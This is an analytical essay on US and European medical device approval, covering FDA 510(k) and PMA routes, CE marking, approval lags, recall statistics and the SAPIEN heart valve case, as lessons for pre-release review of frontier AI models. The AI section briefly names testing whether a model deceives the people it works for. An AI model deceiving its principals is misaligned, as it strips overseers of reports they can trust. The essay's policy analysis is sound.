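# What medical device approval in the US and Europe suggests about reviewing frontier AI models before release

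## How do the US and Europe decide whether a medical device may be sold, and why compare this with AI?

Medical devices diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but unlike drugs they do not work mainly through chemical action in the body. They include elastic bandages, CT scanners and pacemakers. The United States and the European Union (EU) both require riskier devices to pass premarket review, which is a check before sale by a regulator or another body authorised by law. From the 1990s until 2021, the two reviewed many of the same devices under quite different rules, and the US required more evidence for high-risk devices. Economists and doctors have used that difference to estimate how much time and money stricter review takes and how much patients benefit. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where people disagree about whether the most capable models should be reviewed before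 release.

### The American system

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. It had only limited legal authority over them before 1976 (Jeske and Joyce, *Regulating Medical Devices*, 2026). That year, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sorted devices into three classes by risk.

Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, whose makers must follow general rules such as those on registration and labelling. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as CT scanners, for which FDA can add special requirements such as performance standards. A Class III device, by the legal definition in FDA's *PMA Approvals*, supports or sustains life, matters greatly for preventing impairment of health, or carries a potential, unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Replacement heart valves and silicone breast implants are in Class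 III. A new type of device automatically starts in Class III, whatever its risk, according to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, though FDA can move it to a lower class.

A device's class largely determines how it reaches the market. About two-thirds of newly marketed devices, including most of Class I, are exempt from formal FDA evaluation, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a systematic review of 20 studies of the US and European systems.

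Most devices that FDA reviews take a route called 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The company notifies FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling and argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, the predicate. According to *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata 2023), a guide written for Congress, both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must supply data showing comparable safety and effectiveness, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety question. Most submissions contain no clinical data. The predicate may itself have come through 510(k), so a chain of comparisons can run back to a device that was on sale before 1976. FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, or 82% of all those it cleared or approved that year. Jeske and Joyce note that "cleared" does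 not necessarily mean FDA has looked at safety or clinical evidence on the device's use.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route, and only about 1% of newly marketed devices go through it in full. The company must give "reasonable assurance" that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than compare it with a predicate. FDA decides within 45 days whether the application is complete enough to consider. Its staff then examine the evidence and may send the company a list of deficiencies. A first-of-a-kind device generally goes before an advisory panel of outside experts, whose recommendation FDA usually follows. FDA also inspects the factory. The regulations allow 180 days for all this, but reviews often take longer. Kramer and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 applications from the 2000s in which reviews averaged 513 days, partly because companies amended each application an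 average of 13 times.

The cost is less certain. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites average FDA-related spending of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a PMA device. Trade associations helped pay for the survey behind both figures, which covered 204 mostly early-stage companies, so the figures are best read as rough and possibly high.

Not every Class III device went through PMA. FDA cleared 228 of them through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. The clinical evidence for PMA also does not always come from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Of 123 studies behind the cardiovascular devices that FDA approved through PMA from 2000 to 2007, only 27% were randomised.

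### The European system before 2021

Under EU directives dating from the 1990s, the maker of a medium- or high-risk device had to go to a notified body; no European agency approved devices (European Commission, 2012). Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that EU states designate to assess devices, and manufacturers pay them. There were around 80. Once any one of them had issued a certificate, the manufacturer signed a declaration that the device conformed to the rules and attached the CE mark, which allows a device to be sold throughout the EU.

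Europe had its own risk classes, also numbered up to III. For class III devices, the European Union's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) let the manufacturer either have its full quality-assurance system assessed or have the notified body examine a specimen of the device, combined with controls on production.

Companies also had to prove different things in the US and Europe. To get a CE mark, a company only had to show that its device worked as intended and that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Kramer and colleagues. For the FDA, it also had to show that the device was effective. For a heart valve, working as intended means roughly that the valve opens, closes and stays where the doctor put it. Effectiveness means that patients who get the valve live longer or feel better than they otherwise would, which a company can rarely show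 without a comparison group.

Outsiders could do little to check how well the notified bodies did their work. In a 2013 regulation, the European Commission acknowledged that they varied in competence and in how strictly they applied the rules. The bodies also generally kept their evidence to themselves, whereas FDA must by law publish a summary of the evidence when it grants a PMA. This secrecy has hindered research. For *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) could not get the evidence behind European approvals, so they used assessments that their institute had prepared for the Austrian health ministry a year or more after the CE mark. Another team, whose work Kramer and colleagues review, asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for clinical data and other details, and four supplied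 them.

In May 2021 the stricter EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) took the place of these directives.

### One heart valve under both systems

The Edwards SAPIEN valve went through both the US and European reviews. It treats severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The device is made of cow tissue on a steel frame. A doctor folds it onto a balloon, threads it up from an artery in the groin and expands it inside the diseased valve, so the patient doesn't need open-heart surgery.

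According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011) for the valve, an early study began in January 2005 and stopped after five patients. Three had died, two valves had moved out of place, and there had been one stroke. The maker, Edwards Lifesciences, changed the device and the study design, introduced training for doctors, and began a second study that December.

Edwards got clearance in Europe first. In September 2007 it announced that its valve had the CE mark for patients at high risk from conventional surgery or unable to have it, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *CE Mark Approves Transcatheter Heart Valve* (2007). Sales outside the United States began the next month. The notified body's file is not public, but the Austrian assessment from 2008 gives an idea of what doctors knew at the time. It found ten case series (reports on treated patients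 with no comparison group) on valves of this kind, the largest covering 86 people.

In the United States, Edwards had to run a trial. From May 2007 to March 2009, it enrolled 358 patients whom surgeons had judged inoperable. It randomly assigned half to receive the valve and half to receive standard care, which for most included stretching the old valve with a balloon. After a year, 69.3% of the valve group were alive, compared with 49.3% of the standard-care group. The valve group also had more strokes and more injuries to blood vessels.

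The FDA put the application on a faster track in November 2010. In July 2011, its advisory panel voted 7 to 3 that the valve was safe for these patients, 9 to 1 that it was effective, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA approved the valve on 2 November 2011, a little over four years after the CE mark, but only for inoperable patients, a narrower group than in Europe. As a condition of approval, Edwards had to follow the trial's survivors for up to five years. It also had to study about 1,100 new patients, looking at strokes and at how surgical teams improved with practice.

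Edwards estimated that doctors had by then implanted 7,054 of the valves commercially. FDA did not think this experience could replace the trial. The European registries had no control group. It was also unclear how sick the patients were, because surgeons did not have to confirm that a patient was inoperable and the risk score they used could overstate a patient's risk up to threefold.

Less than a year of the four-year gap passed between the valve entering the faster track and its approval. Most of the rest was spent enrolling patients and waiting to see how they fared. The same trial caused the delay and produced the evidence, so it is awkward to count one as a drawback and the other as a benefit. If American patients outside the trial resembled those in it, about 20 more in every 100 would have been alive after a year with the valve. But nobody had that number in 2007, and four years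 of European sales did not produce it. If the trial had shown that the valve lowered survival, the same wait would have protected patients.

### Harm after the sale

Premarket review cannot catch every fault, and Sarata notes that FDA's review is not designed to. Regulators therefore also use postmarket surveillance, which means collecting evidence on a product's safety and performance after it goes on sale. Much of it depends on reports of adverse events, which are deaths, injuries or malfunctions that someone connects with a device, whether or not the device caused them. FDA warns against using its database of these reports to calculate event rates or compare devices.

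A recall is the correction or removal of a marketed device because of a defect or risk, so a repair can count as one. Companies nearly always recall devices voluntarily, after negotiating with FDA. FDA classifies recalls by seriousness, and Class I recalls are the most serious, even though Class I devices are the least risky.

Researchers often use recalls to measure safety because recalls are easy to count. Kramer and colleagues consider this method flawed and give a persuasive example. The Sprint Fidelis, a wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart, fractured more often than expected. The FDA received 679 reports about it without identifying the problem. The recall came in October 2007, three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases. The number of recalls a country records depends on how hard people look for faults, as well as on how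 many faults there are.

### What "review" could mean for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases or uses it. For instance, testers might check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people it works for.

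A law that requires "review" of such models could impose any of three duties on the developer:

- to test the model and publish the results
- to let outsiders test it
- to wait for permission before releasing it

A law can require a developer to publish test results, allow outside testing, or get permission before release, without requiring the other two. A developer that only has to publish can release a worrying model the same day it publishes the test results that show the problem. Outside testers without a veto can delay a release only until they finish testing, and only if the law makes the developer wait for them. Under a permission rule, release is illegal until a government agency, like the FDA, or a private body, like those that certify medical devices in Europe, agrees to it.

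Where device review applies, both the US and Europe require companies to get permission before selling. Research on device review therefore bears most directly on proposals to make AI developers wait before releasing a model, and only loosely on proposals to make them publish information. Premarket approval (PMA) in the US also combines several requirements: the company runs trials, outside experts question the results, the FDA publishes a summary, and the device can't be sold in the meantime. If PMA does make devices safer, it is hard to tell which requirement is responsible.

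Medical devices are worth studying because the same products were reviewed under two sets of rules, American and European, at about the same time. This is rare, since a country usually has one set of rules and nobody sees how a product would have fared under another. Comparing a country before and after a reform helps, but technology and medical practice change over the same years. When a device is sold in both the US and Europe, the product is roughly the same, although the patients, doctors and habits of reporting problems differ.

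These comparisons show a trade between speed and safety only if stricter review causes products both to reach people later and to do less harm once they arrive. Either difference could have another cause. A company might launch late in America because it chose to apply late. American patients might suffer fewer injuries because European doctors had already spent four years learning to use the device and the manufacturer had fixed what went wrong. Waiting would then have made Americans safer because Europeans took the early risks, and the benefit would disappear if everyone waited.

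## How much earlier did devices reach European patients?

Before 2021, Europe authorised new high-risk devices about three years ahead of the United States, but it was barely ahead on devices that took the 510(k) route. The clearest comparison of the two groups comes from Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They used press releases and other announcements to find 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that had received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA had also authorised 206 of these. Europe came first for 129 (63%) and the United States for the other 77.

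The approval lag between Europe and the US depended heavily on the American route. The median was 1 month for 510(k) devices and 36.3 months for devices with a new PMA, according to *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an account of the study on the cardiology news site TCTMD. About 40% of the 206 devices went through 510(k) and 21% through a new PMA, so the 36.3-month median is based on roughly 43 devices. Most of the others had a PMA supplement, which is permission to change a device that already has a PMA.

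### Devices that needed no trial

An industry group, the California Healthcare Institute, had found much the same for 510(k) devices a few years earlier in *Competitiveness and Regulation* (2011), a report meant to show that FDA was too slow. David Gollaher, who ran the institute, and Simon Goodall of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) collected dates from 12 companies for 205 devices that FDA had cleared through 510(k) without clinical trials. From 2004 to 2007, the United States was one to nine months behind Europe, depending on the year.

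After that the gap closed. By the institute's yearly averages for 2008 to 2010, weighted by the number of devices, the United States was about 18 days ahead. Kramer and colleagues, reviewing the study, give an average American delay of 18 days by 2010, but they seem to have the direction backwards. Either way, the difference is under a month.

Kramer and colleagues also report that, of 105 510(k) devices for which FDA wanted no new clinical data, the United States cleared 65 first. (They print this as 57%, but 65 of 105 is 62%.) Gollaher and Goodall drew a different conclusion from the same 105 devices, that Europe was more likely to authorise a device first if its European risk class was higher. That may be right, though the lowest class contained only four devices. The companies were a convenience sample, and nobody peer-reviewed the work. Still, Gollaher and Goodall had every reason to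 look for an American delay, so their finding of little delay here is more believable.

### High-risk devices

For PMA devices, every study found Europe well ahead. The most detailed is BCG's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), which American and European trade associations sponsored. BCG started with all 401 original PMAs FDA granted from 2000 to 2011. It excluded 85 devices never sold in Europe and 14 with no available marketing history, then found a CE mark date for 172 of the remaining 302. Where it knew only the year, it assumed 1 December, which if anything understates the lag.

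In *Pre-marketing authorization of new medical devices in the European Union* (2013), Abraham, Gholmie and colleagues started with 514 new devices that FDA listed as approved between 2000 and 2012. They found both US and European approval dates for 201, of which 85% were approved first in Europe. Gollaher and Goodall studied 46 PMA devices from the 12 companies in their sample. Ralph Jugo, a regulatory consultant, examined 42 PMA applications that had gone before FDA's advisory panels, in a 2008 study that Kramer and colleagues review. He found 23 devices approved in both places, all of them first in Europe, but had to estimate some of the European dates. Wild and colleagues looked up the US regulatory status of the cardiovascular devices in their Austrian assessments.

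| Study | High-risk devices with both dates | European lead |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | 172 | mean 3.6 years, median 2.9 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 201 (new devices on FDA's list) | mean 2.6 years, median 2.4 |
| California Healthcare Institute | 46 | mean about 3 years |
| Hwang and colleagues | about 43 | median 3.0 years |
| Jugo | 23 | mean 3.5 years |
| Wild and colleagues | 7 (cardiovascular only) | 3 to 7 years |

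These studies are less independent than the table suggests. They cover overlapping years and must share many devices, and Goodall worked on two of them. The lags also vary widely around the averages. Jugo's ran from 34 days to 8.5 years, and a few very late devices pull BCG's mean well above its median. But only a large error could make a small lag look like three years, and the studies with weaker methods found lags similar to the rest.

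It is less clear whether the lag was growing. BCG's average rose from 38 months for devices approved in 2000–2005 to 47 months for 2006–2011, and Abraham and colleagues found an increase of about 2.5 months a year. The California institute later reported a lag of 46.3 months for 2008–2012, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The institute's 2011 claim that the lag had grown from 1.2 years in 2004 to 3.9 years in 2010 is more striking but much weaker. It compares five devices with three, and the average was already about four and a half years in one of the years between.

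### Devices that reached only one market

A device has an approval lag only if both the US and Europe eventually authorise it, and many devices are never authorised in both. Of Hwang and colleagues' 309 devices, 103 had no American approval. Wild and colleagues found 27 CE-marked devices for ten kinds of cardiovascular treatment, of which only seven had FDA authorisation and 12 had neither authorisation nor the FDA's permission for an American trial. Some makers of those 12 may have meant to sell only in Europe.

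Leaving these devices out can make the lag look too short. Watchman, an implant meant to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, got its CE mark in 2005. FDA rejected it in 2009, and its maker was still waiting for a decision on a second application when Wild and colleagues did their search in 2014. The lag had already reached nine years, but their range of 3 to 7 years doesn't include it because FDA had not yet approved the device.

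For other devices, a lag may not have harmed American patients, because a delay only harms them if the device would have helped. Symplicity, a treatment for high blood pressure that drugs do not control, got its CE mark in 2008. Its large American trial missed its main effectiveness target in 2014, and the company suspended the approval process. Jugo also found five devices that Europe had approved and FDA later rejected, on average 4.7 years after the European approval.

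BCG also set aside 85 devices that were on sale in the United States but not in Europe. Hwang and colleagues could not have found such devices, because they started from CE marks. The three-year figure therefore describes devices that were good enough for FDA and that companies thought worth selling in both markets. It should not be applied to every device that got a CE mark.

### Where the clock starts and stops

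Some of the disagreement about the lag arose because people measured different periods. For 2010, Kramer and colleagues set the California institute's figure of 3.9 years beside FDA's own figure of 1.2 years, as though they were rival estimates. The institute 's figure runs from the CE mark to FDA approval, while FDA's starts when it received the application. Both could be true of the same device if its maker applied to FDA 2.7 years after getting the CE mark.

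The institute's own estimate of American review time in 2010, 27 months for 17 approvals, is the figure to compare with FDA's 1.2 years, and it is still nearly double. This may be partly because the institute counted calendar days, including those when FDA was waiting for the company to answer questions. *Patient Access to Medical Devices* (Basu and Hassenplug, 2012) reports that PMA reviews completed in 2011 averaged 13.1 months, of which FDA used 8.4 and the companies 4.7.

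In BCG's data, FDA approved a device an average of 42.8 months after the CE mark, and its review took 20.4 of those months. The other 22.4 months, or 52% of the lag, passed before the company applied to FDA. European review took about 3.4 months, according to a survey of 11 companies. So companies filed roughly 26 months later in the United States than in Europe, and FDA then took roughly 17 months longer to decide than European reviewers did.

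Those 26 months also matter to a dispute over when patients could actually get a device. Most European patients depend on public insurers, which decide separately from the CE mark whether to pay. Basu and Hassenplug, who both worked at FDA, argued that the wait for this decision cancelled out Europe's advantage. They estimated that the decision took about 18 months for innovative devices in Britain, 36 to 48 in France and 71 in Germany. American insurers usually paid soon after approval. Five devices that they followed took an average of 15.3 months to get from application to payment in the United States, 26.3 in France and 30.8 in Italy.

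The estimates count time from when the company applies in each place. Critics in *Patient Access to Medical Devices*, an exchange of letters by Smith, Nexon and Hassenplug (2012), pointed out that this leaves out the time a company spends developing a device before it seeks approval, when the American route requires much more. If the five devices had BCG's average head start of 26 months in Europe, French patients would still have had them about 15 months before Americans, and Italians about 10 months before. Germans, on the 71-month estimate, would have had them later than Americans. These figures come from different samples, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that three years overstates how far ahead most European patients were.

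Doctors' caution may have narrowed the gap further. Thomas Hwang, citing work by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, told TCTMD that when a device is approved in Europe before a clinical trial, doctors there make little use of it until the results come out.

### What filled the time before filing

No study has measured how much of the 26 months came from clinical trials and how much from the companies' own decisions. BCG says it did not examine individual firms' strategies. The available evidence comes from single cases and interviews.

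The SAPIEN heart valve shows how a trial alone can cause a long lag. Edwards began enrolling American patients four months before it announced the European CE mark, so a late start in the United States hardly explains the four-year gap. BCG's financial model of a typical high-risk device also assumes that development and clinical work take longer in the United States, at two and a half years compared with one year in Europe.

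Manufacturers also complained to BCG that agreeing on a trial with FDA was slow and unpredictable. A company needs FDA's permission before it tests a risky device on American patients. Some said that FDA changed what clinical data it wanted, or that new FDA staff had to learn about the device from scratch. These companies had a grievance, and their trade associations were paying BCG. If their complaints were accurate, though, FDA could have shortened this part of the lag without accepting weaker evidence.

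The gap also depends on which market a company chooses to enter first. Venture capitalists told BCG that they would not back a device company unless they expected it to earn money in Europe while it worked towards American approval. A small firm might therefore sell in Europe first and use the income to pay for the American trial. FDA does not impose that wait, but the firm would have less reason to wait if the trial cost less. Regulation does seem to influence companies' choices. After Europe adopted stricter rules, 89% of firms in a survey said they would put American approval first, according to BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*.

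The 510(k) devices reached European patients almost no earlier than American patients, even though they faced the same agency and their makers were just as free to start in Europe. If FDA were slow at everything, or if American companies preferred to launch in Europe whatever the rules, these devices should have reached the US years late, as the PMA devices did. The obvious difference is that PMA normally requires clinical evidence and 510(k) usually does not.

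The comparison is imperfect because PMA devices are also newer and riskier, and their applications go through factory inspections and often an advisory panel. But those steps come mostly after the company has applied, and more than half of the lag came before. The most likely explanation is that most of the delay came from the clinical trials FDA required, including the time companies spent negotiating and paying for them. Even if FDA had reviewed applications as fast as the notified bodies did, BCG's figures imply that the average high-risk device would still have reached the American market about two years after the European one.

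## Were devices approved first in Europe less safe?

Devices approved first in Europe were roughly twice as likely to have a safety alert or recall as devices approved first in the United States. This finding comes from a single study of 309 devices by Hwang and colleagues, which is also the source of some of the approval lags above. Nobody has shown that Europe's lighter review caused the difference, or that American patients fared better as a result.

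### The 309 devices

Of these devices, 245 were cardiovascular, 36 orthopaedic and 28 neurological. The researchers searched public American, British and German records up to January 2016 for recalls, safety notices and software upgrades that fixed faults, according to TechNewsLit (2016). They found at least one of these for 73 devices (24%), including a heart-assist system that could stop without warning.

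Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States.

The European group contains both the 129 devices that FDA authorised later and the 103 that it had not authorised. News accounts often got this wrong. TCTMD described all 232 as devices still without American approval, while OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons, described a comparison among the 200 or so devices approved on both sides. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* described the groups correctly.

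The study's main result is a hazard ratio of 2.9. The hazard here is the rate at which devices with no alert so far get their first one, for example the share of devices with three alert-free years that get an alert in the next month. On average over the follow-up, this rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest difference to a very large one. For recalls alone, excluding other alerts, the ratio was 4.6.

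The raw percentages, 27% and 14%, give a ratio of about 1.9, smaller than the hazard ratio of 2.9. (Cardiac Rhythm News prints 2.1, which does not match the counts.) If alerts came at a steady rate and every device had the same follow-up, these percentages would correspond to a hazard ratio of about 2.0, which explains only a little of the gap. The rest must come from the statistical model, which adjusted for time, field of medicine, regulatory route and company size.

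The model also had a separate term for devices approved only in Europe. If that term worked in the usual way, the 2.9 comes from comparing the 77 American-first devices with only the 129 Europe-first devices that both sides eventually approved, whereas the 27% covers all 232 Europe-first devices. The Europe-only devices may have lowered the 27%, because their faults would rarely appear in American records.

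### Other explanations for the difference

A device that has been on sale longer has had more time to fail, which could distort the raw percentages. The hazard ratio should largely correct for this because it compares devices of the same age. A bigger concern is that the model didn't account for how many patients used each device. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand will surface sooner in a device with 50,000 users than in one with 500.

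Hwang and colleagues' selection method may have made devices launched first in the United States look safer than they were. The study started from devices with CE marks, so a device launched first in the United States was included only if its maker also brought it to Europe. Makers would be less likely to do that with a device that had already had problems in the United States. Devices launched first in Europe did not have to reach a second market to be included. The effect is probably modest, though, because 510(k) devices typically reached the two markets within about a month of each other.

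The two groups also contained different kinds of device. PMA devices, which treat more dangerous conditions and have more recalls than 510(k) devices, were usually approved first in Europe. That alone could produce a gap like 27% against 14%, even if both systems reviewed devices equally well. Adjusting for the regulatory route and the other factors made the ratio bigger, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Two PMA devices can differ greatly in novelty and risk, and the 103 devices without American authorisation had no American route to adjust for.

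European authorities may have issued alerts more readily than American ones. That would seriously distort a comparison of the number of alerts in Europe and America, but it matters less here. All 309 devices had a CE mark, so a British or German habit of issuing notices about small faults would have raised the count in both groups. If trivial notices explained the difference, it should also have shrunk when the researchers looked at recalls alone, but it did not.

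Hwang and colleagues suggest that the devices Europe approved first were at an earlier stage of development. This seems the most likely explanation, since whoever approves a device first gets it before its maker has fixed the early faults.

If so, stricter review may partly move harm from the market into trials, and a comparison of recall counts would leave that harm out. For example, recall statistics don't include the three deaths in the SAPIEN valve's early study, because the device was not yet on sale. There are still good reasons to prefer that early harm happen in a trial, where the patients are few and have agreed to take part in research, and investigators are watching closely.

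The American-first group also had only 11 devices with alerts. If five more had had alerts, the group's share would have risen from 14% to 21%, and the raw ratio would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.3. The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The finding is also an association between a device's approval history and its faults, not a comparison between American and European patients. Doctors on both continents eventually used the 129 devices that both sides approved. To find out whether waiting protected Americans, we would need to know how many of the faults came to light before FDA approval, and how many patients on each side had the devices by then.

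### An industry count that found no difference

Five years earlier, the Boston Consulting Group had found almost identical numbers of serious recalls in Europe and the United States. Its report, *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011), estimated that Europe had about 105 between 2005 and 2009. Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota had counted 118 in the United States over the same years, or 106 without diagnostic tests and radiology, which the consultants also left out. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, sponsored the consultants' study.

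Europe had no central public list of recalls, so the consultants had to build one. National authorities had sent the European Commission 1,412 reports of serious safety problems in those five years. The reports were confidential, but some authorities published the safety notices that companies sent to customers. The consultants matched these notices to the Commission's list for Germany, Switzerland and Ireland, and used the regulator's alerts for Britain. They had to leave France out because its notices had no matching reference numbers.

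This gave them 849 notices. They removed 216 about diagnostics and radiology, read the other 633, and graded each by FDA's definitions of severity. They graded 102 as serious, then dropped 17 that were not really recalls, such as reminders about proper use. Where FDA had graded the same recall, they used its grade instead, which left 63 serious recalls. Since 849 is about 60% of 1,412, they multiplied 63 by 1.66 and got 105.

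Kramer and colleagues doubted several of these steps. Without a central reporting system, it is hard to know whether the Commission's list was complete or whether 1.66 was the right factor. The multiplication assumes that the notices the consultants could not find were as likely to be serious as the ones they found. Europe and the United States may also have had different thresholds for a recall.

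The consultants' grading was also unreliable. Of the 45 recalls they called severe that FDA had also graded, FDA had put 27 in its middle class. FDA had also put five recalls they called "moderate" in its most serious class. If they made errors at the same rates on notices with no American match, the European total would be about 91 rather than 105, a fairly small change that makes Europe look better.

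A more basic problem is that equal numbers of recalls do not mean equal safety. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not calculate a European recall rate, because there was no public count of devices approved or on sale. But they thought the rate might be slightly lower than in the US, since Europe probably approved more devices. A lower rate would suggest safer devices only if European authorities were as good as FDA at finding faults. If they found only half the share of faults that FDA did, equal numbers of recalls would mean that Europe had twice as many faults.

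The consultants also matched 126 European notices to American recalls of the same product, which gives some evidence of how fast authorities reacted. Of the 23 most serious notices, 12 appeared first in the United States and 11 in Europe, so neither side was clearly slower. Of the 103 moderate ones, 61% appeared first in Europe, probably because most European authorities just posted the company's notice while FDA wrote its own report. The comparison cannot include faults that only one side noticed.

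Kramer and colleagues concluded in 2012 that it was unclear whether the US or European system achieved better outcomes for patients. Hwang and colleagues later provided the systematic comparison that had been missing, but they measured alerts and recalls rather than how patients fared, so the 2012 conclusion largely stands. There seems to have been no second study of the same kind. The recent *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* repeats the finding that devices approved first in Europe have more alerts and recalls, and still notes how little data Europe makes public.

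### How the denominator changes the answer

People have also drawn opposite conclusions about the two American routes from recall statistics. Zuckerman and colleagues' *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011) looked at 113 of the most serious US recalls from 2005 to 2009. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through 510(k), usually without clinical trials. A later study of heart devices found the same share, with 112 of 157 devices in serious recalls from 2013 to 2022 having come through 510(k), according to HealthDay's *Before and after market testing rare for cardiovascular devices* (2024). These shares alone don't show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous.

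But FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves through PMA, so 510(k) devices would make up most recalls even if they were safer. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that AdvaMed paid, divided the number of serious recalls by the number of devices that had come through each route. The rate was 0.16% for 510(k) and about five times as high, 0.85%, for PMA.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues did this more carefully in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021). They took every device that FDA cleared through 510(k) or gave an original PMA between 2008 and 2017, and looked for recalls through 2019.

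| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all devices with a recall | 97% | 3% |
| Share of the route's own devices with a recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share of the route's own devices with a Class I (most serious) recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The third and fourth rows use the same recalls, but 510(k) looks worse in the third and PMA looks worse in the fourth. After accounting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues estimated that the hazard of being recalled for any reason was 2.7 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls alone, the ratio was 7.3.

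Other researchers had tried to correct for the number of devices and still found that 510(k) devices did worse. One study cited by OrthoBuzz put their risk at 11.5 times that of PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues suspect that these researchers counted each PMA supplement as a separate device, though a single device can have dozens of supplements. One of the studies counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 in ten. Of those 310, 16 had Class I recalls, a rate of 5.2%. With 6,000 devices, the same 16 would have given a rate of about 0.3%, and PMA would have looked safer than 510(k).

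It isn't obvious which count is right. FDA treats a supplement as a modification of the original device and files any recall under the original's number. Dubin and colleagues followed FDA, but they accept that a long series of supplements can in effect produce a new device. For example, the fault in Sprint Fidelis, the defibrillator wire that fractured, came from a change made under a supplement, so the recall went on the record of an older device.

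Even with a perfect denominator, these rates would be weak evidence of whether PMA works. FDA sends the most dangerous devices through PMA, so a higher recall rate among them doesn't show that the review is lax, just as a higher death rate in intensive care doesn't show that intensive care kills people. To judge the review, one would need to know how often the same devices would have failed without it.

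### What a recall count leaves out

Researchers disagree on how many serious recalls there were in the United States from 2005 to 2009. Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113, Hall 118, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, 140. Estimates of the serious-recall rate differ much more. Hall's work gives a rate of about 0.45% for 510(k) devices, nearly three times Battelle's 0.16%. According to Davis and colleagues, Hall based his rate on average yearly submissions, while Battelle divided by all clearances since 1998.

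William Maisel instead followed devices over time and counted recalls of every severity. He found that 7.4% of 510(k) devices had a recall within five years. All three figures could be correct, but each would give a reader a very different idea of how often these devices go wrong.

A recall can cover a handful of devices or millions. Kramer and colleagues describe a study of 70 serious American recalls between 2004 and 2006, which together covered more than 28 million units, about 12 million of them insulin pumps or blood glucose meters. Counting each recall once gives a fault in a rarely used implant the same weight as a fault in a product that millions of people rely on.

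Changes in reporting can be large enough to hide any change in safety. In Britain, companies' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, according to a study by Heneghan and colleagues that Kramer's team reviewed. Medical devices surely did not become 12 times as dangerous in four years, and the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year throughout. Anyone relying on the notices would have seen a safety crisis that did not show up in the alerts.

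Some faults also go years without a recall because nobody has spotted them. The FDA missed the pattern in its Sprint Fidelis reports partly because the reports varied in quality and partly because it had so many others to deal with. In one later year, it received more than 870,000 reports about medical devices, according to *Europe Has A Chance To Force Medical Device Companies*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Sprint Fidelis would have looked safe for another year if the doctors who published their cases in 2007 had waited until 2008.

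Holtzman and Redberg (2025), in *From Registry to Reality*, list the weaknesses of FDA's adverse event database. Some events are reported late, twice, in the wrong category or not at all. Between 2003 and 2007, FDA documented a review within 60 days for far fewer than half of the reports. The obvious remedy is to search hospital and insurance records for problems instead of waiting for reports. FDA's device centre set up a network to do this in 2016, but it did not begin monitoring its first two devices until December 2024 and had published no safety results by late 2025. American insurance claims and health records still do not consistently identify which device a patient received.

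European records have similar gaps. Holtzman and Redberg describe a review of 46 European registries, which collect data on patients with heart or joint implants. The reviewers compared what each registry published with a list of 33 good practices. The typical heart registry reported on a third of the practices and the typical joint registry on 60%. Data quality and safety were among the weakest areas.

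These gaps affect Hwang and colleagues' result too, but unnoticed faults would distort their ratio only if faults were easier to miss in one group than in the other. That could have made the ratio too high or too low. Doctors may watch a new kind of implant more closely, for instance, while fewer authorities monitor a device sold only in Europe.

### Devices that Europe accepted and FDA refused

If the FDA rejects a device that Europe has approved, Europeans' experience with it should indicate whether the FDA was right. Both critics and defenders of the FDA have cited such cases.

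Jugo found no safety problems reported in Britain, France or Germany for the five devices in his sample that FDA had rejected after European approval. He concluded that the European system was quicker and asked for less proof without putting patients at risk. Five devices are too few to support that conclusion. If each had the 27% chance of an alert that Hwang and colleagues found for devices approved first in Europe, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of the five had one.

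More importantly, a lack of safety reports doesn't show that most of FDA's objections were wrong. Some devices in Jugo's sample did raise safety concerns, but FDA's reasons for rejection also included flawed studies, missing data, results that were not statistically significant and a failure to show any clinical benefit. A device that never breaks may never be recalled, even if it does nothing for the patient. The patient has still gone through a procedure for nothing, and may have missed a treatment that works.

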